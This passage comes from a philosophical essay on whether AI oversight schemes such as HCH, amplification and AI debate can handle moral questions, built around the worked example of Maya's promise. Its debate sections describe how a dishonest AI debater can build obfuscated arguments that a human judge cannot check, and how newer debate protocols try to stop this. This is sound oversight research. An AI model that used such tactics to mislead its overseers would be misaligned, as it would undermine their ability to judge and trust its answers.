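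Barbara Herman came to a similar view through Kant. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on a person's maxim, the principle behind an act, but the person has to put the maxim into words before testing it. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. He could truthfully describe himself as moving his arm, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants, and the test may give a different result for each description. Herman answers that people acquire "rules of moral salience" through upbringing and moral training. These rules pick out the features, such as lying or injury, that a person has to take into account when describing an act, but they don't prescribe what to do.

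Herman's *Moral Literacy* (1997) compares moral competence with other kinds of literacy. Someone who knows the titles and dates of many famous operas is not musically literate if Mozart and Verdi sound alike to them. Herman also stresses that people do not choose their upbringing, and that it can leave them with values inadequate for the moral tasks they will face. In a tree made of copies of one person, every node has had the same upbringing and will tend to overlook the same things.

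Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, objects that noticing is only a preliminary to practical judgment. Someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing an incident as bullying rather than teasing already suggests what to do. The dispute matters little for a tree of subquestions, because somebody has to notice the bullying in either case.

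Rules of moral salience could supply a checklist for the root, with questions such as "Has anyone in this story lied?" In Maya's case, that question would bring up her brother's lie at once. But Tsu (2020) objects in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that no finite list can be complete, because any feature can matter in the right setting. Doing something on a Tuesday normally doesn't matter morally, but it may if the funeral of a friend who died saving your life is that day.

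A checklist should catch common omissions, and a general entry about gratitude or promises could cover such cases, but someone still has to see what in a case falls under each entry. Tsu describes a man who promises his girlfriend he will wear yellow shoelaces on a date and forgets after a long day's work. He takes promises seriously, and he changes his laces as soon as she reminds him, but his commitment to keeping promises did not make him notice the laces.

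### The question that Maya's root did not ask

Suppose the root has read Maya's whole story, including how her brother got the promise, but treats the remark about the doctors as family background and so never asks how he got her to promise. The node that considers the promise receives only its own question and reports that the promise is a serious reason for silence. The root weighs this against the other replies and concludes that Maya should say nothing. Every reply in the transcript is sensible and undisputed, so the root and anyone who checks its work have reason to be confident in a wrong answer.

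A larger tree could make this worse. Subquestions about the promise might cover how much promises between siblings matter and whether a prisoner has a special claim to privacy. Good answers would strengthen the case for silence without making anyone more likely to consider the lie.

Finding the gap requires comparing the root's list of questions with the story, and the lower nodes see neither. The node that considers the promise cannot tell whether the root has already checked how the brother obtained it. It can add "unless he deceived her" to its reply, but the root may ignore that condition if it has dismissed the doctors as background. The node that considers the father's grief has no reason to think about the promise.

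Sending every node the whole story would reveal the lie, but it does not help when no question comes near the missing consideration. All five of the root's questions are about telling the father or keeping silent. None asks whether Maya could ring her brother and persuade him to tell their father himself, which may be the best thing she could do. Five nodes could read the whole story and answer their questions perfectly without mentioning this option.

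Training could then spread the omission. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, H′ learns to predict which subquestions H would ask. If H habitually overlooks some kind of consideration, H′ will learn to leave it out, and X will learn from the resulting answers.

### A good set of questions can exist without anyone finding it

Writers on factored cognition distinguish two claims. The first is that every question can be split in some way that would lead a person to the right answer by steps they can check. The second is that a tree of people would find that way of splitting it. To separate the claims, they imagine a "decomposition oracle" that tells each node the best subquestions to ask. HCH depends on both claims, but with such an oracle it would depend only on the first.

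For Maya's question, the first claim looks plausible. Adding "How did her brother get her to promise?" and "Could he tell their father himself?" would fix most of the problem. The second claim is more doubtful. Knowing what matters in Maya's case is a large part of knowing what she should do, and people usually find good questions by working on a problem. A person might start with the father's claim to know, learn how little time he has, and only then wonder whether the brother could ring him. A root with fifteen minutes can go back and forth like this only a few times, and a helper asked to suggest questions would face the same difficulty.

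HCH could in principle try every way of splitting a question. Suppose the root wants the best five subquestions from a pool of only 1,000. There are about 8.25 trillion sets of five, and trying each for fifteen minutes would take more than 200 million years of work. Some advocates reply that a tree can be very large. If each person consults two copies of themselves and the tree goes 99 levels below the root, it contains about 10³⁰ people, enough to do a great deal of searching. With perfect distillation, an AI could learn to imitate that tree in 99 rounds.

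But a search also needs some way to recognise success. A search for a mathematical proof can stop when a checker accepts one. A search through sets of moral questions would produce many verdicts, some for telling and some for staying silent, and somebody would already have to know what matters to decide which set was best. The root could avoid that choice by asking all 1,000 questions, which would take only 250 hours, but at half a page each the replies would fill 500 pages, and the root would have to decide which to read.

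### Asking what has been left out

A remedy that takes less computation is to send one more node the whole story and the list of subquestions, and ask what the list omits. Unlike the other nodes, this one can compare the list with the story. The root can also ask several helpers, since only one of them has to notice the gap. If each has an independent 40 percent chance of noticing it, at least one of five will do so about 92 percent of the time. By contrast, a majority vote among judges who are each right only 40 percent of the time is less accurate than a single judge.

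The drawback is that the root has to pick out the good suggestion from a longer list, most of it unimportant. That should be easier than thinking of it unaided, as it was for Tsu's man with the shoelaces, who needed only a reminder. Asking a fresh copy of the same person therefore guards well against tiredness and haste, but it does little about a blind spot the person has had since childhood, because every copy shares it.

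People with different moral outlooks could write the first questions instead. A hospice nurse might ask what Maya's father still has to settle, and a former prisoner might ask how it feels to learn that your family has been hiding your sentence. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes collecting this kind of knowledge with a chatbot. It interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a particular choice, rather than stopping at general words such as "honesty". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quiet counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

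The chatbot records each value as a short list of such criteria. Participants then say which of two values is wiser for a given situation, for example because one corrects an "error or omission" in the other. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the result was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Some values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, ranked highest although nobody had designated these people as experts.

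Klingefjord and colleagues want to use these records as a target for training AI models, but a list of what experienced people attend to is already close to a list of subquestions. Such a list could give the root in Maya's case questions that its own experience had never taught it to ask. The participants' approval shows that they found the process fair, not that the lists were complete. The root would also have to recognise which recorded situations resemble Maya's, which again requires a sense of what matters.

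### Giving an opponent a reason to look

In debate, two AI systems compete to persuade a human judge, and they look for the right questions so that no human has to. If one argues that Maya must keep her promise, the other gains by pointing out that her brother got the promise by lying. The judge can confirm this by reading one sentence of the story.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. One problem was that an argument could mislead even though each of its claims was correct, as the replies in Maya's tree do. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to each round: given the questions and answers provided, which overall answer is better? An opponent can use this question to argue that the claims, though true, do not support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano did not design it for moral omissions,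 but an opponent can also use it to point one out.

However, debaters have a reason to raise only what will persuade the judge. If the judge thinks a promise is binding however it was obtained, mentioning the lie won't help a debater win, so it may never come up. Debate can therefore make up for a judge's failure to notice a fact, but it helps less when the judge cannot see why the fact matters.

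Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not solve, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater argues from many subclaims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims are all true is about 1 in 1,000. Both debaters can know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. The judge can't tell this argument from an honest one that is long and complicated. Barnes and Christiano were able to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied.

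Honest debaters also had trouble, because a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with them on a single step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect, and it seems even less reasonable for a step such as "the father's claim outweighs the brother's shame". They add that an expert can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. If moral judgment is partly like this, an honest debater may lose despite knowing that Maya should tell her father.

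*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to remove the advantage of obfuscation. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If she cannot find one that is wrong, Bob wins, so hiding a flaw where nobody can locate it no longer helps her. Some correct arguments also lose under these rules, namely those whose conclusions change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly.

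*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice again splits her claim, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to contest. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice cites two thirds of the papers and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching her by checking one cited paper at random. If she cites only 50 papers, a single misreported one would defeat her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it. He can instead win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

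This matters for moral arguments because holism makes many of them sensitive. For example, the argument that Maya's second promise binds her requires that she knew about the lie by then, that her brother did not threaten her, that he has not released her since, that keeping the secret is permissible, and so on. If there are 20 such conditions and Alice has lied about one, Bob has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. If each condition rests on 20 more, and each of those on another 20, his chance falls to 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 64 for arguments like the one about two thirds of the papers. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgments only by asking for them can do substantially better. An argument that depends on one known fact, such as the brother's lie, does not have this problem.

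Both protocols also rely on an assumption, stated by Li and colleagues, that people can easily check that correct answers to the subquestions would give the correct answer to the main one. People can check this when the question is about a majority of papers, but an omission undermines the assumption. Maya's five questions could all be answered correctly and the verdict still be wrong, and the hard part is noticing this. The mathematics therefore protects a judge more from false answers than from an incomplete list.

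### Do language models notice what matters?

If AI systems are to write the subquestions, look for omissions or argue against each other, it matters whether they pick out the right features of a case. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discerning What Matters* by separating the ability to notice relevant features from the rest of moral reasoning. They asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weight them, explain why each matters, reach a conclusion, and say what further information they would want. Other people then compared pairs of answers without an expert answer key.

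The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research and 590 assessors. Four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a score implying that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 percent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

Kilov and colleagues suspected that the stories had made it easier to identify what mattered. Typical test cases leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that make the moral issue obvious. For the second experiment, they chose 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and kept irrelevant details in. With 586 new assessors, three models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been slightly ahead of people in the first experiment, fell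 to a score implying that assessors would prefer its answer about 41 percent of the time. None of the models did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This fits Blum's view that a person can deliberate well and still fail to notice what they should be deliberating about.

The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only the first answer from each model. Also, the assessors were members of the public, so a model that raised a point most people overlook might have received no credit for it. That may help explain why the professional philosophers in the second experiment did no better than anyone else.

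The models in that study are now old, and later work is more favourable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models identified substantially the same relevant features in moral cases after researchers added distracting text, irrelevant details and long chat histories. This is good evidence that such clutter no longer distracts them, but a model that always overlooked the same feature would also pass the test.

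Checking for completeness is harder, because somebody has to write the full list. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging a model's reasoning about 1,000 cases. Each case had at least 20 criteria, which were supposed to cover every important consideration. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses the results and attributes part of the models' poor performance to the wording and coverage of the criteria. So even experts trying to be exhaustive seem to have left gaps. The reanalysis concludes that current models can identify and weigh the considerations in a structured dilemma, but may still fail in messier settings where they have to discern what matters for themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, denies that current models have robust moral competence.

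Kilov and colleagues' last task, saying what further information would help, is the closest to finding omissions. In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than people at noticing what mattered in the story but better at this task. Such a model might overlook the lie if Maya mentioned it in passing, yet ask how her brother got her to promise if she left the lie out.

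## What is lost when each deliberator has little time and no involvement?

Suppose Maya's root asks good questions and sends every node the whole story. Each node is still a stranger who thinks about her family for a few minutes and then moves on. Maya has known her father all her life, can come back to the question tomorrow, and will have to live with what she does. The people in a tree may therefore lack feeling for the people affected, the chance to change their minds over weeks or years, and any responsibility for the outcome.

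### How long does a node think?

Christiano's early account of considered judgment gave a person a few days for each question. Later, Saunders allowed between 15 minutes and a day, and Ought suggested 15 minutes in its 2018 talk. In that talk, Ought modelled each person as a fixed rule that turns whatever is on the page into the next action, so the person starts with no memory of the case and keeps none afterward.

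Ought set still smaller budgets when it tried the method with real people. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants, who worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds for each workspace. Ought found that these limits made people divide up their thinking, but suspected that the frantic pace made the problems harder than necessary. It came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, and giving them longer to think.

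Four hundred characters is about 70 words. A node could think about them overnight and would still know Maya's father only from that short description.

### Feeling as a way of seeing

Martha Nussbaum, following Aristotle, argues in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that emotion is part of moral perception. In her view, someone who knows a friend has died but feels no grief has not fully taken in what has happened. On this account, a node that reads "he has little time left" may reason correctly from that fact and still not see what Maya sees when she sits by his bed.

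Care ethics grew out of Carol Gilligan's work in psychology, which contrasted moral thinking that applies impartial principles with moral thinking that tries to keep relationships intact. Gilligan associated the first with men and the second with women. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that later studies found little support for her claims about the sexes, but the contrast is useful without them. Someone who cared mainly about relationships would ask how Maya could stay close to both her father and her brother. That question might well lead to the idea of ringing her brother, which none of the root's five questions raised.

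Joshua May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, argues that emotion alone influences moral judgment very little. He imagines being moved by a video of the Syrian refugee crisis and only then realising that his country should take in refugees. His compassion matters because it directs his attention to suffering he had not fully recognised, and he reaches the judgment by reasoning about it. Surprise at an unexpected mathematical claim directs attention in the same way, so he thinks this role of emotion is not specific to morality. He adds that feelings often follow from judgments. For example, people feel sorry for a student who missed classes because of a car accident, but not for one who missed them to go away with friends.

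May also discusses experiments that try to change moral judgments by changing feelings. In a famous 2008 experiment, people who breathed in a foul smell judged incest more harshly than people who did not. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of many such experiments in 2015, and May takes their meta-analysis to show that the effect is tiny and may not exist. But the disgust in the 2008 experiment came from a smell and had nothing to do with the act being judged, whereas grief for a dying father is about the father. May makes the same distinction, since he thinks disgust at a corrupt politician usually responds to something morally relevant, while disgust at a smell does not.

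If May is right, a node can judge well without feeling much, provided that something else directs its attention to the facts it would have noticed with more feeling. A vivid description of the father could do this. But whoever writes the description has to know which details a more involved person would have noticed, so a lack of feeling makes it harder to choose what to send and what to ask.

### Verdicts in eight seconds

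Joshua Greene's dual-process theory predicts that time pressure will change people's moral judgments. According to Greene, people react quickly and emotionally against harming someone, and need time and effort to conclude that the harm is justified because it saves more lives.

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested the effect of time pressure on 67 psychology students in Basel. The students read ten dilemmas, such as whether to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. One group had at most eight seconds to say whether the act was morally right, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In dilemmas that involved hurting a person directly as a means of saving others, 52 percent of the hurried answers rejected the harm, compared with 31 percent of the slow ones. The groups did not differ reliably on the other dilemmas. In a second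 experiment, 80 students were told either to answer quickly or to deliberate, and the figures were similar, at 50 and 32 percent.

Another 34 students spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then gave an intuitive answer. They rejected the harm 31 percent of the time, the same rate as those who had deliberated. Perhaps people benefit from leaving a question alone for a while, which a node cannot do if it answers immediately.

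Later, larger studies cast doubt on the main result. Tinghög and colleagues tested about 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some had to decide quickly, and others while doing a distracting task. Neither the time pressure nor the distraction changed their answers to four dilemmas, or how much money they gave to charity when they could have kept it.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants, including those of Suter and Hertwig and of Tinghög and colleagues. The studies varied how much people could or did think by using time limits, distracting tasks, mental tiredness or prompts to reflect. More thinking made people more willing to accept harm for the greater good by 0.06 of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. If answers follow a bell curve, a person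 with more opportunity to think would be more accepting of the harm than a person with less about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Rehren also found signs that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished, and one standard correction moved the estimate to −0.02.

Prompts to reflect have a similar record. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to make people more reflective by giving them a short test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People who took the test before judging moral dilemmas accepted harm for the greater good more often than people who took it afterwards. But each sample had fewer than 100 people, and Rehren's combined result includes them. Asking people to think about the reasons for their choices seems to have the opposite effect, making them pay more attention to moral rules, according to *Thinking About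 Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023). A node that must write down its reasons is in much the same position, so the format of a tree might itself shift its verdicts.

These experiments measure which answer people choose, but they can't show whether the hurried answers were worse, because nobody knows the correct ones. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), a study from outside the lifeboat tradition, gives a better idea of what haste can do. Participants played a two-player game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other, and could then punish their partner. Under time pressure, they punished exploitative partners less often, but their general inclination to punish, regardless of what the partner had done, increased. They responded less to the facts of the case, which would be a serious fault in a node considering an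 unusual promise.

The evidence is fairly reassuring for nodes with 15 minutes. Suter and Hertwig's slow group had only three minutes, and their hurried group answered in under three seconds on average. By that standard, every node in Ought's proposal is slow, and even 90 seconds is a long time. But the experiments do not compare 15 minutes with the few days that Christiano first imagined, so they do not show what people lose by having minutes instead of days.

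### Verdicts without the usual feelings

Some evidence about the role of feeling in moral judgment comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is involved in emotion. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six such patients and compared their answers with those of healthy people and of patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The six were more likely than either group to approve of directly harming one person to save several. They answered other kinds of dilemma normally.

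A review of later work, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that such patients also decide faster in these cases and show weaker bodily arousal. The link between arousal and judgment may also hold for healthy people. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that those with weaker skin responses to the dilemmas are more likely to endorse the harm.

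Another finding in the review is closer to Maya's problem. Patients with this damage tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they judge attempted harms and accidents differently than other people do. Such a judge might see little difference between a brother who lied about the doctors and one who misunderstood them. In both cases Maya made her promise because of a false belief, but only the liar has lost much of his right to complain if she breaks it.

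These patients are a poor model of a calm, distant node, because brain damage may remove much more than feeling. The review suggests that they have trouble considering anything beyond what is in front of them. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more emotional arousal than healthy people and rejected the harm more often. The two groups differ from healthy people in opposite directions, which suggests that feeling contributes to ordinary verdicts in such cases but does not show that those verdicts are right.

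### One thought too many

In an essay reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams denied what the discussion so far assumes, that more careful deliberation is better if people have the time and feeling to do it well. His example is a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might want to show that he is permitted to save her. Williams thought the wife might have hoped that her husband's motivating thought would simply be that she was his wife. If he also thinks that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many".

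Christiano's account of enlightened judgment has people ask every question that seems relevant before they commit themselves. Williams's husband would be at fault for doing this. Even if he had time to consult a tree of 2,047 people, and they unanimously told him to save his wife, asking them would reveal something wrong with his marriage.

Advocates of amplification can answer that judging rightly is different from acting well, and that a tree only has to judge. The husband can jump in without thinking, and a philosopher can work out afterwards whether he was right. People could also use a tree in advance to decide what kind of spouse or daughter to be, and then act without consulting anyone. This seems a good reply as far as the verdict is concerned. Many defenders of impartial moral theories similarly offer them as a standard for acts, not as something to think about during a rescue.

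The distinction is harder to maintain when somebody asks the tree what to do and follows its answer. Suppose a man asks whether he should visit his dying father, given that the train is expensive and he has a busy week. The root could split this into the father's interest in a visit, the cost of the ticket and the lost work, and then conclude that he should go. That verdict is right, but the root has treated the busy week as a serious consideration, when a good son would hardly have noticed it. A friend would be more likely to tell him that he shouldn't need to ask. A root could give that reply too, but splitting the question makes it less likely, because every subquestion is based on the man's framing of the problem.

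Maya's question is different. Her brother and her father both have a claim on her, and her hesitation shows that she takes both seriously. Williams's example doesn't suggest that she should act without thinking. But if she tells her father the truth only because a tree of subquestions led to that answer, he may be disappointed to learn why, since he might have hoped that she couldn't bear to lie to him.

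### What distance can correct

Judges do not hear cases about their own relatives, because involvement can distort judgment as well as inform it. Unlike a stranger, Maya dreads the conversation with her father, and she may also be angry with her brother and too ready to decide that his lie releases her.

Feeling can also lead people to favour whoever is most vivid. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more to a hunger charity after reading about one named child than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A root advising on how to spend money for the greatest social good should resist that pull. But when the researchers put people in a more detached, calculating frame of mind, they gave less to the child and no more to the millions.

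May's review of the evidence suggests that distance protects judges from stray moods less than one might expect. If a bad smell hardly affects moral judgment, there is little to gain by shielding judges from it. The main benefit of distance is that a stranger does not share Maya's stake in the outcome. But Maya's stake comes with knowledge of how her father took earlier bad news and whether her brother is usually honest with her.

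A tree can combine involved and distant deliberators. Distant nodes could check Maya's description for distortions, and Maya, or someone close to the family, could then do the weighing. This would put the involved person at the root and strangers below, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' training scheme the person at the root is as much a stranger to the case as everyone else.

### Changing one's mind over months

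Some moral judgments change slowly without any new facts. Iris Murdoch describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him and finds his wife common, noisy and childish. The mother is perfectly polite, and she knows she may be snobbish and jealous. Over time she reconsiders her daughter-in-law and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Murdoch supposes that the young woman may have emigrated or died, so only the mother's view of her changes.

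Ought expected a tree to have difficulty with concepts that people learn over weeks, and these concepts develop in a similar way. Ought's example is a reader halfway through a mathematics textbook, who can solve problems that would have baffled them on the first page because earlier exercises have built habits they may be unable to state. If the mother's second look depends on this kind of gradual change, a node that reads about the daughter-in-law for 15 minutes will probably return something like the mother's first opinion.

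One reply is to give nodes more time. This takes a lot of human time if people have to provide the training examples. Christiano and colleagues used at least 6,000 calls to a program standing in for H on each of their simple puzzles. At 15 minutes each, 6,000 answers from a person would take 1,500 hours, less than a year of full-time work. At three eight-hour days each, they would take 144,000 hours, or about 72 working years. Longer turns would also let unwritten understanding build up, which short turns are meant to prevent. The mother's change of mind consists largely of such understanding.

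The other reply is that a chain of nodes could carry a long reflection forward in notes. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes Relay, a 2018 experiment in which Ought tried something like this with programming. Each player worked for ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle that needed a computer program, then left notes and code for a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. One person alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes on such a puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four.

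The longest chain had 41 players working ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total. An error in a single line of its code survived to the end because no player could find it in one turn. One participant recalls opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Players made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole problem.

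Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion, since the players were inexperienced and many worked on only a few puzzles. Teams with practice might do much better. But a chain of moral deliberators would face extra difficulties. The programmers could check a finished answer on a website, but nobody could tell the moral deliberators that an early note, such as "the promise still binds her", was wrong. And the next step in learning to see someone more fairly is rarely clear.

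Notes can also lead the next person to settle a question too early. In the discussion of Relay, one of its organisers mentions an experiment in which people passed on advice about using a tool. Those who received a theory of how the tool worked sometimes did worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting. If the mother had written "she is common, though I may be jealous" and passed the question to a stranger, the stranger would have known about the possible jealousy but might still have accepted the word "common" without looking further.

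Notes work best for the arguments in slow reflection. A chain could record each objection to Maya's view and the best answer to it, and later nodes could improve on both. It would be less able to reproduce changes of mind that come from experience. For example, Maya might think differently about secrets after a friend's parent died without learning a secret. The copies in HCH all start with the same person's past, and they have no such experiences between turns.

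### Who answers for the verdict?

Maya's friends would advise her carefully partly because they would have to face her afterwards, but a node never has to face anyone. If Maya tells her father and he spends his last week in despair, the node that wrote that there was no medical reason for silence did its job, and so did the root that relied on it. Each could truthfully attribute the verdict to another node.

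It is unclear how much this affects the quality of the advice. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts two kinds of research on patients with ventromedial damage. In the dilemmas, the patients only say what someone ought to do, and their answers have no consequences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split real money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The patients who calmly approved of harm in the dilemmas were more likely than other people to reject unfair offers, which cost them money. So a person's verdicts on imaginary cases may be a poor guide to what they would do with something at stake.

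A tree is in the position of someone answering the dilemmas. That is acceptable if Maya wants only an opinion, since many good advisers have no personal stake in the outcome. Designers could give the root some sense of responsibility by telling it that a real woman will read its answer tonight. During training, this would usually be false because most questions would be practice, and people who knew that might take less care.

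People also learn from being responsible for their advice. A friend who advised Maya to tell would hear how the conversation went, and might regret the advice and give different advice next time. Nodes could receive such reports if Maya agreed to write them, and X could train on the results. But her father's reaction would not show whether she was right to tell him. He might take the news badly and still have been entitled to it, so the people reading the reports would need the same moral judgment they were supposed to be learning.

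## Can comparison with settled cases be divided up?

Nobody has a verified answer to Maya's question, but people can compare her situation with simpler ones in which hardly anyone doubts what to do. This way of settling hard cases is called casuistry, and the clear cases are called paradigm cases. Casuistry might suit a tree of subquestions better than weighing does, because each node would judge a complete situation instead of reporting how much promises matter in general.

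### From clear cases to doubtful ones

Theologians and lawyers practised casuistry for centuries, until critics gave it a bad name by accusing its practitioners of excusing anything. Jonsen and Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They think moral understanding lies mainly in recognising typical examples of things such as cruelty, fairness and lying, whose merits even a small child "knows at a glance". On this view, a person can be sure that a particular lie was wrong without having a theory of lying.

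According to *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a casuist first describes the circumstances (who did what, when, where, how and by what means). The casuist then picks out the relevant maxims, which are short rule-like sayings such as "tell the truth", and looks for similar cases with a generally accepted solution. The comparison helps decide which maxim should "rule" the case, as *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* puts it. In Maya's case, "keep your promises" competes with "tell the truth".

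Casuists arrange cases by type, with the clearest first. A series on secrets might begin with someone who promised to keep a friend's secret and keeps it from a gossip. In later cases the person asking has more and more at stake, and later still the friend got the promise by lying. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* quotes Jonsen as writing that the method lets people "appreciate the shift from moral certainty to moral doubt".

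The verdict becomes less certain with each step away from the clear case. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each step has a 95 percent chance of leaving the verdict unchanged, independently of the other steps. The verdict on the clear case then has a 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 60 percent, of still holding after ten steps. The old casuists graded their verdicts accordingly, from certain to barely probable. A root could do the same and tell Maya that she should probably tell her father.

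### The commissioners who agreed

Jonsen and Toulmin drew on their experience with the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which began work in 1974 after researchers had abused people in medical studies. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Toulmin worked for it. The members came from different religious and philosophical traditions but agreed on what researchers may do. In Toulmin's account, quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *The Value of Consensus* (1995), the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles to justify their shared conclusions and the humanists to humanist ones, and they "could not agree why they agreed about it".

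The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such a consensus an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies the idea to AI. People who would never agree on a list of principles might still agree on how an AI should handle a set of cases.

However, the National Academies point out that the Commission's Belmont Report did set out the general principles on which its recommendations rested. Beauchamp, who worked on the report, recalls that the Commission struggled with principles for years. So the members eventually found principles they could all sign, though these were very general.

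The Commission was also quite unlike a tree of subquestions. Its members talked to one another for years, and each could consider a whole issue. Their agreement was evidence because they were so different. A verdict that both Catholics and humanists reach probably does not depend on the peculiarities of either tradition. Agreement among eleven copies of one person would be weaker evidence, because they would tend to agree whether or not they were right.

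### Maya's case beside three others

Casuistry translates easily into subquestions. One node looks for settled cases that resemble the new one. For each settled case, another node lists the similarities and differences, and further nodes consider whether each difference matters. The root then decides. Suppose that Maya's root asks for similar cases and gets these three:

- Ana's friend has told her in confidence that she is pregnant, and a curious colleague asks Ana about it. Ana should keep the secret.
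- Ben promised a workmate to keep quiet about a project, because she falsely said that their manager wanted it secret. Once Ben learns of the lie, he may talk about it.
- A teacher knows that a young boy has been missing school. The boy is ashamed of it, but the teacher should tell his father.

Ana and Maya each made a promise and now face a direct question. But Ana's friend did not lie to her, and the colleague asking Ana is only curious, whereas Maya's father is asking about his own son. Both differences matter, so Ana's case gives little support for Maya staying silent.

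Ben's case resembles Maya's because a lie produced the promise in both. They differ because nobody will suffer if Ben talks, while Maya's brother will be ashamed if she does. The teacher's case suggests that a father's claim to know outweighs a son's shame, but the teacher had promised nothing, and the boy is a child. Maya's brother is a grown man with more right to decide who knows about his life. Given these replies, the root would probably favour telling, with moderate confidence.

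### A ranking built from past decisions

In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty works out a more exact way of using past decisions. He wanted to explain how earlier courts' decisions bind later courts and still leave them some freedom. In his model, a court that decides a case ranks the reason it gives for the winning side above everything that favoured the losing side. A later court may decide as it likes as long as its own ranking does not contradict the existing ones.

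Horty (2025) illustrates this with two parents who treat each other's decisions as precedents. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine, although she has not finished her dinner. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same thing, but he has not finished his dinner or done his homework. Jack cannot cite the unfinished dinner as a reason to refuse, since Jo has already ranked being nine or older above it. But he can cite the homework, which no earlier decision has ranked.

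The test is short enough to write out. Let r be the set of considerations that a decision gives as its reason, and let O be the set of all considerations on the losing side. The decision ranks r, and any larger set that includes r, above O and anything contained in O. Let r′ and O′ be the same two sets for a past decision that went the other way. The two decisions conflict exactly when

r ⊆ O′ and r′ ⊆ O

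where ⊆ means "is contained in". In other words, the new reason already lost to r′ once, and r′ is present again.

Here are the three settled cases in this form, each with only its main considerations:

| Past case | For silence | For telling | Decision | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | promise | direct question | silence | promise above direct question |
| Ben | promise | lie | telling | lie above promise |
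| Teacher | shame | own child | telling | own child above shame |

Maya has a promise and her brother's shame on the side of silence. On the side of telling, she has a direct question, a father asking about his own child, and a lie. Her root can now test each possible reason:

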